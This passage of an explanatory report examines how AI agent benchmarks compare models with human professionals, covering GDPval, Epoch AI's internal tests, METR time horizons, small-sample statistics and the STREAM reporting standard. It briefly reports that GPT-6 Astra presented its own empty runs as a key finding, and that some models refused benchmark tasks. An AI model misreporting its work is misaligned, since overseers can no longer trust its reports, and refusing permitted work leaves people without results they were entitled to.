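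Here M is the model's running time, R is the review time, w is the chance the output is usable, and H is the time the expert would need alone. The speed-up is H divided by the expected time. The calculation assumes that M is four minutes and that review takes an hour, about as long as a GDPval comparison. It uses the win-or-tie rate as a rough stand-in for w. That rate was 38.8% for GPT-5 at high effort, according to the chart in TechRadar, and 74% in OpenAI's later update. The last column assumes that experts overstated H by 24%.

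| Chance that the output is usable | Speed-up if H is 7 hours | Speed-up if H is 5.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 38.8% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 74% | 2.4 times | 2.2 times |

The hundredfold advantage shrinks to between 1.2 and 2.4 times, and correcting the estimated human time barely changes it. How often the output is usable matters more, and a win rate does not measure that directly. Work that loses to an expert's might still be good enough, so the real saving could be larger. An expert could also miss a mistake in review, and the apparent saving would then come with lower quality work.

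Patwardhan and colleagues could not get cost estimates for Claude, Gemini or Grok, so their cost analysis leaves out the model that ranked first on quality. Still, GDPval's speed and cost figures are more meaningful than any that rely on time alone, because it combines estimated times with a direct comparison of quality.

### An employer's own standard

A company considering handing work to an agent may only want to know whether the agent's work is acceptable, not how the agent compares with professionals in general. Epoch AI has tested models on this basis, using tasks from its own work.

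The project began in February 2026, when one of its researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks trying to get agents to do them, and the agents failed all three. The larger test that followed had 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, group into graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each of six models received its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context as a new employee would. Each had one attempt, without human help.

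Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its staff, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported an average of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The remaining items may be the hard ones, so they caution that this score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra limited text length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

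The November results covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks. If the tasks and rubrics stayed the same, Anthropic's model improved considerably within weeks and OpenAI's did not. Two Claude models did reach contractor level when analysing a data centre.

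That last result is unusual because it gives some indication of which level of expertise an agent has matched, while most benchmark scores can't distinguish a contractor's level from an employee's. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about replacing GDPval's expert judges with models.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks remained in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Including it would have made the result about one in twelve instead of zero. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks as models master them, the test will always make models look unready, however much of the organisation's work they have taken over.

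The standard is also based on what people are expected to do rather than on their measured performance. Employees can ask questions, get comments on a draft and revise it. If new employees had one attempt and no help, some of their work might also score 82%. The test therefore shows that Epoch AI can't yet hand these tasks over to models completely, but it doesn't measure the gap between the models and its staff. The 11 tasks also come from one research organisation, so the results are weak evidence about other employers.

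### What each substitute can settle

The substitutes answer different questions, and some require more human work than others:

| Substitute | What it helps to settle | Main source of error | Extra human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated times | Human side of speed and cost | Too long by 24% on average in the one check above; larger errors possible on single tasks | Very little |
| Edit logs | Human side of speed and cost | Breaks and debugging count as work, and some reading does not | Almost none |
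| Expert references | Whether the grader accepts a perfect result | The author knows what the grader requires | None beyond building the benchmark |
| Blind comparison | Whether agents' finished work is as good as a professional's, and how often it falls short | One author's work represents a whole profession | About an hour per comparison, for every model |
| Employer's standard | Whether one employer would accept the work, and sometimes which level of worker it matches | Nobody measures whether staff meet the standard in one attempt | Grading by hand, for every model |

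For a manager, the last two are often more useful than a human success rate would be. They are much less useful for working out what score on OSWorld 2.0 would put agents ahead of people. That depends on how often people pass the same grader, which none of the five measures.

Benchmark makers could use blind comparison more widely, since many already have the finished work they need, such as the authors' own documents for the 110 KNOWS tasks. If each comparison took an hour, experts could compare one agent's documents with the authors' in 110 hours, a third of the 330 hours that one new human attempt at each task would take. But Gill and colleagues tested seven configurations, and comparing all of them would take 770 hours. With more than three configurations, blind comparison would take longer than the new human attempts.

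## The case for measuring people: what collected baselines involved and showed

Some researchers think a score means little until people have attempted the same tasks. *ABC-Bench*, a biosecurity benchmark, includes a precisely specified human baseline among its seven design principles because readers need one to judge how much a new model adds to what people can already do. Srivastava and colleagues tested people on AppSci-Bench partly because few agent benchmarks include a human baseline.

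METR has taken this approach furthest. It has professionals attempt the tasks it gives to agents, records how long they take, and expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time.

### What METR collected

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used about 170 tasks from three sets. Sixty-six are single steps that take seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The rest come from RE-Bench, which gives people about eight hours to do as well as they can on a research engineering problem. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.

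Outside contractors attempted the longer tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other participants.

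METR used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of that time went into 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about 4.5 hours per attempt. At an illustrative rate of $75 an hour, the work would cost about $190,000 before bonuses.

These data include a human success rate, which none of the common substitutes provides. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes, but they give the number of attempts as 558 in one place (a 51% success rate) and about 460 in another (62%). The two totals are probably consistent, because the larger one includes RE-Bench, where people aimed for the best score they could get rather than simply passing or failing. The smaller one covers only HCAST, so 62% is the better estimate, and it is close to the 61% used above to interpret OSWorld 2.0.

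Professionals with a financial incentive to succeed fell short in nearly four out of ten attempts at tasks that METR had confirmed were possible. METR also screened out people who used forbidden AI tools, so a few of those attempts may have been disqualified rather than failed. Still, anyone who assumed that people always succeed would have greatly overestimated human performance.

METR has measured human completion times for 76 of the 97 HCAST tasks. It estimated times for the other 21 from sources such as its own quality checks and the length of similar tasks. Someone had completed each of those 21 tasks, but not under baseline conditions. METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours because people were given roughly that long. An agent passes one of these tasks if it reaches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

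### From human times to a time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, METR first gives each task a single human time, the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. This gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70.

The agent then attempts each task about eight times. METR marks every run as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

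Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose an agent gets these results on three tasks:

| Human time | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 of 8 | 75% |
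| 1 hour | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 8 | 25% |

A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.55 fits all three results, so the agent's time horizon is one hour. On the same curve, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are only about 10 minutes long. Real data are less tidy, so the curve passes between the points rather than through them.

The best model in the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.70 and a success rate of about 11% on eight-hour tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore fail about half of one-hour tasks but might still complete some that take a full workday.

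Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of models released since 2019 and found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They are more confident in this trend than in any one model's horizon. If the tasks are easy for AI models in general, every horizon is too long, but the growth from one model to the next changes much less.

The method depends on human time being a good guide to how difficult tasks are for agents. It was a good guide on these tasks, where a linear fit to the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success across tasks. The method has an advantage over an ordinary benchmark score because it puts models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one scale.

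### Which errors affect the human times

METR's times are probably too short for hard tasks, because they include only successful attempts. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in one hour, another finishes in two, and the other two give up after four. The recorded time is the geometric mean of one and two hours, about 1.4 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed eight hours each, the geometric mean for all four would have been about 3.4 hours.

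The speed bonus also shortens the times, since few people work as fast as they can all day. It may lower the success rate too, if some participants hurry and make mistakes. Shorter times make agents look less capable, because an agent that succeeds half the time on this task gets credit for 1.4 hours of human work instead of 3.4. Leaving out failures probably shortens the times more on long tasks, where more people fail, so it could also make growth in the horizon look slower than it is.

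A time horizon also doesn't show how reliable an agent is compared with people. METR records how long people take when they succeed, then finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon is about as reliable as people if half of them succeed on two-hour tasks, but much less reliable if 90% do. The horizon is the same in both cases, so readers also need the human success rate at each task length.

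Lack of context, by contrast, lengthens the times. METR's participants knew their field but had never worked on the particular project. In a small additional test, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer an hour would take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

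That difference is far larger than the 24% by which experts overestimated task times in the APEX-Agents check. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a factor of 5 to 18 changes the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about 16 to 29 months. Who is timed can therefore matter much more than whether the times are measured or estimated.

Measured times are still better than estimates when the estimates are more accurate for some tasks than for others. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of task times. The horizon of recent models appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the annotators underestimated the easiest tasks in particular, which would make weaker models' horizons too short. Suppose a weak model's true horizon is 10 minutes and a strong model's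 is 80, which is three doublings. If the estimates reduce the weak model's horizon to 5 minutes but don't change the strong model's, the growth appears to be four doublings.

### The shortage of long tasks

The longest tasks are the most expensive to measure, and agents are now good enough that those tasks matter most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a more recent METR estimate that the horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Starting from 59 minutes in March 2025, growth at those rates would give a horizon of 8 to 37 hours by December 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but its upper end exceeds the longest task in the 2025 set, which takes about 30 hours.

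Estimating a horizon well requires tasks both shorter and longer than it. If an agent succeeds on most of the tasks in the set, the 50% point depends on a few long tasks, or on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond the longest ones. Kwa and colleagues projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. To confirm this directly, METR would need tasks that take people hundreds of hours, with several human attempts at each. Three successful attempts at one 167-hour task would take 501 hours, a fifth of all the human time in the 2025 data.

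Forecasters already rely on these timings. Tadepalli models whether AI progress could keep accelerating through software improvements alone, without more computing power or human researchers. One input is how quickly AI systems become able to do more research tasks. Tadepalli derives it from the growth in time horizons and the distribution of human completion times, assuming that the share of tasks that take people longer than t is proportional to t^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then divides the share of tasks still out of reach by 2^k, so the share halves if k = 1 and falls by 29% if k = 0.5.

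The resulting measure of capability growth is 3.45, above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Better timings of long tasks would improve the estimates of both the trend and k. They would not settle the forecast, because more of the uncertainty comes from how quickly AI systems become more efficient at using computing power.

### Where human time is a weaker guide

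Agents' success follows human time less closely on some other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* grouped its desktop tasks by estimated human time and counted how many were hard for agents, meaning that five models had an average partial score below 0.3:

| Estimated human time | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

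Longer tasks were harder, as METR's method assumes, but many short tasks were hard too, sometimes for simple reasons, such as a pop-up window that moved before the agent could click it. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time horizons from software tasks carry over only partly to general computer use.

The comparison with METR is inexact because the desktop times are estimates and the thresholds for "hard" are somewhat arbitrary. Errors in the estimates would weaken the relationship even if true human time were a good guide to difficulty. But the moving window is a convincing example of a difficulty that has little to do with task length, and a time horizon measured on programming tasks would not predict it.

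METR's own tasks have a related limit. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or real-time coordination with others. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered agents' average success by about 8 percentage points. The average task had 3.2 of the features, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15, so a time horizon measured on these tasks is probably too optimistic for that kind of work. However, agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks.

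### Four smaller baselines

Most benchmark makers can't pay for 2,529 hours of human work. Four recent benchmarks collected less data, and each made different choices about whom to test and under what conditions:

| Benchmark | Participants | Time limit per task | AI assistance | Main human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppSci-Bench | 2 for each of 7 tasks | 4 hours, not strictly enforced | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | Both attempts and their average |
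| TasteVal | 24 experts, at least 2 for each of 8 tasks | 120 hours, with up to 40 hours of computing | For writing and running code only | Best attempt |
| ABC-Bench | 9 to 13 scored for each of 3 tasks | 5 hours | None | Mean and median |
| ABLE | 11 researchers, each doing 3 tasks | 1, 2 or 4 hours | None | Mean |

In AppSci-Bench, the participant builds an agent for a business, for example one that checks invoices or answers bank customers' questions. The participant must find out what the business needs by questioning a simulated employee. Srivastava and colleagues gave people the same access as the AI agents being tested and scored their work the same way.

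People were better at finding out what to build. They obtained 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 65% for the best model, Claude Opus 5. They kept asking the simulated employee questions throughout the work, while the agent tended to ask everything first and then build. Unlike a score alone, this comparison shows developers something people do that agents could copy.

*TasteVal* tests how well a researcher designs machine-learning experiments. The person or model under test proposes each experiment, and the same AI coder carries it out in both cases. The main result is a ratio:

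Compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If an expert used 40 hours of computing to reach their final score and a model matched it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval included 1, so it may have been no more efficient than the experts.

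The average human run cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for Claude Opus 5.5. If each of the 24 experts did one run, the baseline cost about $219,000, more than METR's 2,529 hours would cost at the illustrative rate. The money paid for long attempts by people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The human runs also showed that the best experts began by measuring how much a result varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. This comparison makes it easier to see how a model could improve, even if it already matches experts on the overall measure.

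When *TasteVal* hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But the experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores. Their performance might have dropped just as much if they had not, so the lower figure is not evidence that the model had fallen behind people.

In ABC-Bench, the specialists averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks. Every model tested beat the median specialist on all three in the runs it did not refuse. The human scores are low for people with doctorates or equivalent experience, perhaps partly because of the time limit. The specialists spent 175 hours on what appear to be 36 submissions, an average of 4.9 hours each out of the five allowed. Two of the submissions were incomplete and went unscored. Many participants probably ran out of time, so the result shows only that models beat specialists who have five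 hours.

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested 11 researchers on three of the benchmark's nine tasks: planning, using specialist software and interpreting its results. All participants met a minimum standard, and seven also had the hands-on experience that the organisers preferred. The difference in experience affects the comparison with the two strongest models:

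| Group or model | Planning | Using software | Interpreting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with minimum qualifications | 48% | 72% | 62% |
| People with preferred qualifications | 58% | 94% | 74% |
| All participants | 55% | 86% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 76% | 92% |

Both models did better than either group at planning and interpretation. On the software task, both models scored below the more experienced people and above the less experienced ones, and the participants as a whole tied with Claude Sonnet 4. The less experienced group had only four members and their scores varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, whether models match experts at using the software depends on which experts they are compared with.

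### The average person or the best one

AppSci-Bench shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice between average and best attempts. Srivastava and colleagues compared people with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent averaged about 54% over the seven tasks, which can be set against three human figures:

| Human attempt used for each task | Human average | Tasks on which the agent led |
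|---|---|---|
| The weaker of the two | 49% | 4, with 1 tie |
| The average of the two | 58% | 3 |
| The better of the two | 66% | 1 |

The same 14 attempts can place the agent ahead of people, slightly behind them or well behind them. The agent's 54% average is also generous because it covers only builds that produced a working agent. The human figures are not directly comparable with the benchmark's headline score of 59.1% for Claude Opus 5, which is stricter than an average because it uses the lowest result from three builds on each test item.

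Using the best attempt makes sense because a benchmark maker can't always tell in advance which participants are skilled or will try hard, and one distracted person's poor attempt would lower an average. *TasteVal* tested whether models could match strong researchers, and comparing them with a weak attempt would reveal little about that.

The drawback is that the best attempt depends on how many people take part. Suppose an agent is exactly as good as the participants, so that its result and theirs are equally likely to come out on top. Then:

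Chance that one agent run beats the best of n people = 1 / (n + 1)

An agent exactly as skilled as the people it is compared with has a 33% chance of beating the best of two people, 25% with three and 9% with ten. It would seem to get worse as more people took part, even though it had not changed. Comparing it with the average human score avoids this problem. *TasteVal* also compared the best human attempt with models' average performance over six runs, which favours people. This makes Claude Opus 5.5's result more impressive, but a model with a multiplier slightly below 1 could still be better than a typical expert.

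Publishing every human attempt avoids having to choose between reporting the average and the best result. Srivastava and colleagues did this in one small table. Readers who want to know whether an agent could replace a typical worker can use the average, and those interested in the limits of human skill can use the best result.

### Specialists or adults in general

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader comparison group, a sample representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and AI systems would be tested on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The framework, developed at Google DeepMind, divides human thinking into ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention.

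They would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each ability. An overall average could hide the weakness of a system that scores above the median on nine abilities and far below it on the tenth. They argue for a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability, and for adults with some education because real work draws on knowledge people gain through schooling.

This is sensible for general abilities but would be nearly useless for ABC-Bench. Specialists averaged at most 33% on its tasks, and most adults would presumably score close to zero, so an agent that succeeded occasionally could outperform 99% of people and still be worse than an ordinary biologist. Conversely, a baseline of professional software engineers would set an unreasonably high standard for everyday tasks such as booking a trip.

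The right comparison group depends on the decision the score is meant to inform. An employer needs to know how the people who now do the job would perform, given their knowledge of the organisation. METR's contractors are a poor guide to that, as the comparison with maintainers shows, but a reasonable one for a company choosing between hiring an outsider and using an agent. Burnell and colleagues accept that their approach does not replace testing a system on the work it will do.

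Pooling groups can make a baseline look more general than it is. The overall average in ABLE combines seven more experienced researchers with four less experienced ones. If the proportions had been reversed, the average on the software task would have been about 80% instead of 86%, and Claude Sonnet 4 would have been ahead.

### Comparing people and AI separately

METR, ABC-Bench and ABLE barred AI assistance, so their human results show what people can do without it. These results are useful for judging what a model adds to human ability, but fewer and fewer professionals work without AI. AppSci-Bench let people use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent in the comparison, so its human scores measure people working with AI. Those scores will become outdated quickly, since the same people might do better with a newer model.

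Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to measuring progress mainly by whether AI beats people. They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so if success means beating a person who works alone, developers will aim for systems that replace people, which could harm wages and people's control over their own affairs. They want researchers to ask how much better people do when they work with AI.

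Kulveit and colleagues also object that separate tests miss qualities that make a good partner. Most benchmarks give no credit for asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty, adapting to the other person or helping them learn. They cite research by Bansal and others in which the most accurate AI system was not always the best teammate, because people found it hard to predict when it would be wrong. Separate tests can also underestimate danger, since someone who wants to misuse a model would work with it and correct its mistakes.

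The argument that benchmarks push developers towards replacing workers is plausible but hard to verify. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate work whatever researchers measure. The point about missing information is stronger, because nobody can calculate a team's performance from its members' separate scores.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests as a cheap way to screen models, and reserve studies with real participants mainly for systems that are close to release. To address concerns about cost, they suggest shared testing platforms and early trials with AI models that imitate human partners. They admit that these models probably miss much of people's bias, tiredness and variety. To deal with differences between participants, they recommend established methods such as testing the same person under several conditions. With long tasks, each condition would need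 a different set of tasks so that participants never repeat one.

The proposed first study would assign real software problems to a person alone, an AI system alone, a person and an AI system working at the same time, and a person and an AI system taking turns. It would measure how many problems each solves, how quickly, and whether people accept the AI system's suggestions when they should. Participants would also work unaided before and after, to test whether they had learned anything.

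Two of the four conditions are the separate tests that the objection is about, and the study needs both of them. Kulveit and colleagues look for results that neither partner could achieve alone, which can be written as:

Gain from teamwork = team's score − the higher of the two scores alone

AppSci-Bench lacks a score for people working alone. Its participants scored 58% with Claude Opus 4.8, and the agent based on that model scored 54% without them. If the same people would have scored 40% alone, the combination did 4 points better than either would have separately. If they would have scored 62% alone, working with the AI lowered their score by 4 points. Srivastava and colleagues would need a second group of participants, working without AI, to find out.

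## How small a human sample would be enough, and what to report without one

Estimates of what a human baseline would cost usually assume that people attempt every task, but many readers could manage with far fewer attempts. A few dozen may be enough to show whether agents are far behind people, as long as the benchmark's makers choose the tasks at random and recruit suitable participants.

### What 30 or 96 attempts can show

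Suppose qualified people attempt n randomly drawn tasks once each, and the grader passes a share h of the attempts. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is:

Standard error = √(h × (1 − h) / n)

A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. If people pass 70% of 30 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084, which gives a margin of about ±16 points. With 96 tasks, the number that experts redid for APEX-Agents, the margin is about ±9 points.

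At 3 hours per task and $75 an hour, the smaller sample costs $6,750 and the larger one $21,600, before overheads. The usefulness of each depends on how well the agent does:

| Agent's score | With 30 tasks (people at 54–86%) | With 96 tasks (people at 61–79%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Far behind, at 23–37% of the human rate | Far behind, at 25–33% |
| 45% | Probably behind, at 52–83% | Behind, at 57–74% |
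| 65% | Unclear, at 76–120% | Unclear, at 82–107% |

When the agent scores 20%, the extra $14,850 for the larger sample buys almost nothing, because both samples show that it is far behind.

The table treats the agent's score as exact, but it also comes from a limited number of tasks. If the agent scores a, and attempts each sampled task once, then:

Margin on the gap = 1.96 × √([h × (1 − h) + a × (1 − a)] / n)

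The agent scores 45%, which is 25 points behind people. The margin of error on that gap is ±24 points with 30 tasks and ±14 with 96, so 30 tasks are barely enough to show that the agent is behind, and 96 show it clearly.

At 65%, the gap is 5 points, with a margin of ±24 or ±13 points. Neither sample can show which side is ahead or that the two are equal. *BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for testing memory strategies in AI agents, likewise warns that an interval that contains zero "establishes neither equality nor equivalence". Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 670 tasks and $151,000, and few benchmarks with long tasks have that many tasks. A small baseline can therefore reveal large gaps but is poor at confirming that agents have caught up.

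A small human baseline would have helped with OSWorld 2.0, whose best agent in June 2026 completed 20.6% of the tasks. If people had passed 61% of a random 30 tasks, the agent's success rate would have been roughly 26% to 47% of the human rate. At the estimated median of 1.6 hours per task and $75 an hour, the human attempts would have cost about $3,600, less than half the price of one run by that agent.

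Benchmark makers don't know h in advance, but they can plan for the worst case of 50%, where the margins are ±18 and ±10 percentage points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 30 attempts pass, it gives a margin of zero, though the true rate could be as low as about 90%.

These margins also depend on what the score is meant to describe. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The formula above is for the wider population. For a fixed benchmark of 110 tasks, a sample of 96 leaves few tasks untested, so the margin shrinks. If half of the variation in human results came from differences between tasks, the margin would fall from ±9 to about ±7. For a sample of 30 tasks, it would hardly change.

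### Drawing the tasks

The calculation works only if every task has a known chance of selection. If benchmark makers instead choose short tasks, or tasks for which they can easily find participants, people will probably do better on those than they would on the benchmark as a whole.

Srivastava and colleagues' results show how much one task can change a human baseline. People averaged 15% on the hardest task in AppSci-Bench, which was to build an agent for a bank's customers. If the human average left out that task but the agent's score still included it, the human average would rise from 58% to 65%, and people's lead over the Claude Opus 4.8 agent would grow from 4 points to 11.

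Benchmark makers can avoid picking convenient items by fixing the sample before anyone attempts it. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about understanding short steps in videos, drew 320 of 3,014 steps with a recorded random seed before collecting any human responses. The paper balanced the sample across 15 scenes and cautions against treating it as a simple random sample of the benchmark.

If a sample has equal numbers of short and long tasks but the benchmark doesn't, the human pass rates need to be weighted by each group's share of the benchmark. Suppose 80% of the benchmark's tasks are short and 20% are long. If people pass 80% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones, the sample's raw average is 55%, but the correct figure for the benchmark is 70% (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30).

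When nobody qualified is available to attempt a task, reporting the gap is better than replacing the task. Replacing a circuit-board task with a spreadsheet task, for example, would make the sample easier. If people attempt 25 of the 30 tasks and pass 18, their pass rate is 72%. The rate for all 30 would be 60% if they had failed the other five and 77% if they had passed them.

### Who attempts the tasks, and how often

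A single attempt per task can be misleading. In AppSci-Bench, two people each built an agent that turns recorded customer calls into structured records. One scored 45% and the other 74%, while the AI system's three attempts averaged 64%. With only one human attempt, the AI would have appeared either 19 points ahead or 10 points behind. The AI's results also varied on an invoice-checking task, where its three attempts averaged 72% with a standard deviation of 38 points.

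NIST separates how much language models' scores vary between questions from how much they vary across repeated attempts at the same question. Models had nearly the same average score, roughly 83%, on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical validity. Compared with their scores on the validity questions, their scores on the table questions varied less across repeated attempts but more from one question to another. Human scores could follow either pattern, and one attempt per task would not show which.

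For the same total number of attempts, repeating tasks gives a less precise estimate than adding new ones. If half the variation comes from tasks, three attempts at each of 30 tasks give a margin of ±13 points, compared with ±9 for one attempt at each of 90 tasks. A reasonable compromise is one attempt at each of 30 tasks and a second attempt, by a different person, at ten of them. That would cost $9,000 at the same rates and give at least a rough idea of how much people differ.

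A small group of participants adds another error. Someone who is careless on one task is likely to be careless on the next, so ten attempts by one person are less informative than ten by different people. If each person attempts m tasks and the correlation between results from the same person is ρ, the margin grows by this factor:

Inflation = √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If three people each attempt ten tasks and ρ is 0.1, an illustrative value, the margin for 30 tasks grows by a factor of about 1.4, from ±16 to ±23 percentage points.

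Some game benchmarks have used very different human samples. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for agents in interactive worlds, describes the human data behind several of them. In GameWorld, two computer science graduate students each attempted all 170 tasks, one as a newcomer and one after practice, so the reference for first-time players is a single person. ARC-AGI-3 had 486 participants from the general public, with ten new players for each game, but the organisers kept a game only if at least two people had completed every level. Their baseline is the number of actions that successful players took, not the human success rate.

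### Scoring agents on the same tasks

*Mind2Web 2*, a benchmark of long web searches, has one of the better small baselines. Seven people made 90 attempts at 30 randomly selected tasks, three per task, and succeeded 54% of the time. An attempt took 18 minutes on average, so the baseline took about 28 hours of work, or roughly $2,100 at $75 an hour, compared with at least 1,000 hours to build the benchmark.

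The margin of error on the 54% is between ±10 points (if the 90 attempts were fully independent) and ±18 points (if repeated attempts at a task added no information). The published standard deviation of 7 points describes variation between attempts at the same 30 tasks and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing those 30. On 83% of the tasks, at least one of the three people succeeded. The expected figure would have been about 90% (1 − 0.46³) if every task had been equally hard, so some of the variation probably came from differences in task difficulty.

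The best agent in 2025, OpenAI Deep Research, succeeded on 28% of tasks, and *Mind2Web 2* concludes that it reached 50–70% of human performance. But the agents' scores cover all 120 test tasks, while the human scores cover only 30 of them. If those 30 were easier than the rest, the agent would look further behind humans than it was. The agents had already attempted those 30 tasks, so reporting their scores on that subset would have required no new runs.

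Testing people and agents on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise if both tend to struggle with the same ones. A difficult sample of tasks would lower both scores, and much of that effect would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. In AppSci-Bench, human and agent scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across the seven tasks.

Humans and agents also need to be tested under matching conditions. *Mind2Web 2* let participants stop after an hour, or earlier if they saw no clear way to finish. The human success rate might have been higher if participants had been offered a bonus for persisting.

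### What STREAM requires

A benchmark maker who collects a small baseline still has to describe it well enough for readers to judge it. The most detailed rules for this come from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the August 2025 reporting standard. It has 28 criteria, each worth one point for full credit and half a point for the minimum. Its rules on baselines cover evaluations with and without human data:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
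|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the organisers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Human results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and time spent on a typical question |
| Reason for having no human baseline | Brief justification | Supporting details, such as a rough cost |
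| Comparison used instead | Another reference point | Why it is useful, and its main uncertainties |

STREAM expects most valid reasons for omitting a human baseline to be that human testing is infeasible, because of cost, law or safety, or uninformative, for example because weaker models already far outperform experts.

As another reference point, STREAM gives the example of an invented panel of eight biosecurity experts who agree, over three rounds of discussion, that a score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. Developers of less advanced models can instead compare them with a stronger model. STREAM warns that comparisons with other models can hide a gradual rise in danger, since each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last.

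These rules cover the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation itself. A developer could earn full credit for describing a baseline of two badly chosen participants, though readers could at least see the problem.

### How three model reports handled baselines

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports gave human expert scores for it, but the Google DeepMind report did not.

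The Google DeepMind report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. Reed and colleagues added human scores for the report's six chemical and biological tests, using published results instead of recruiting participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

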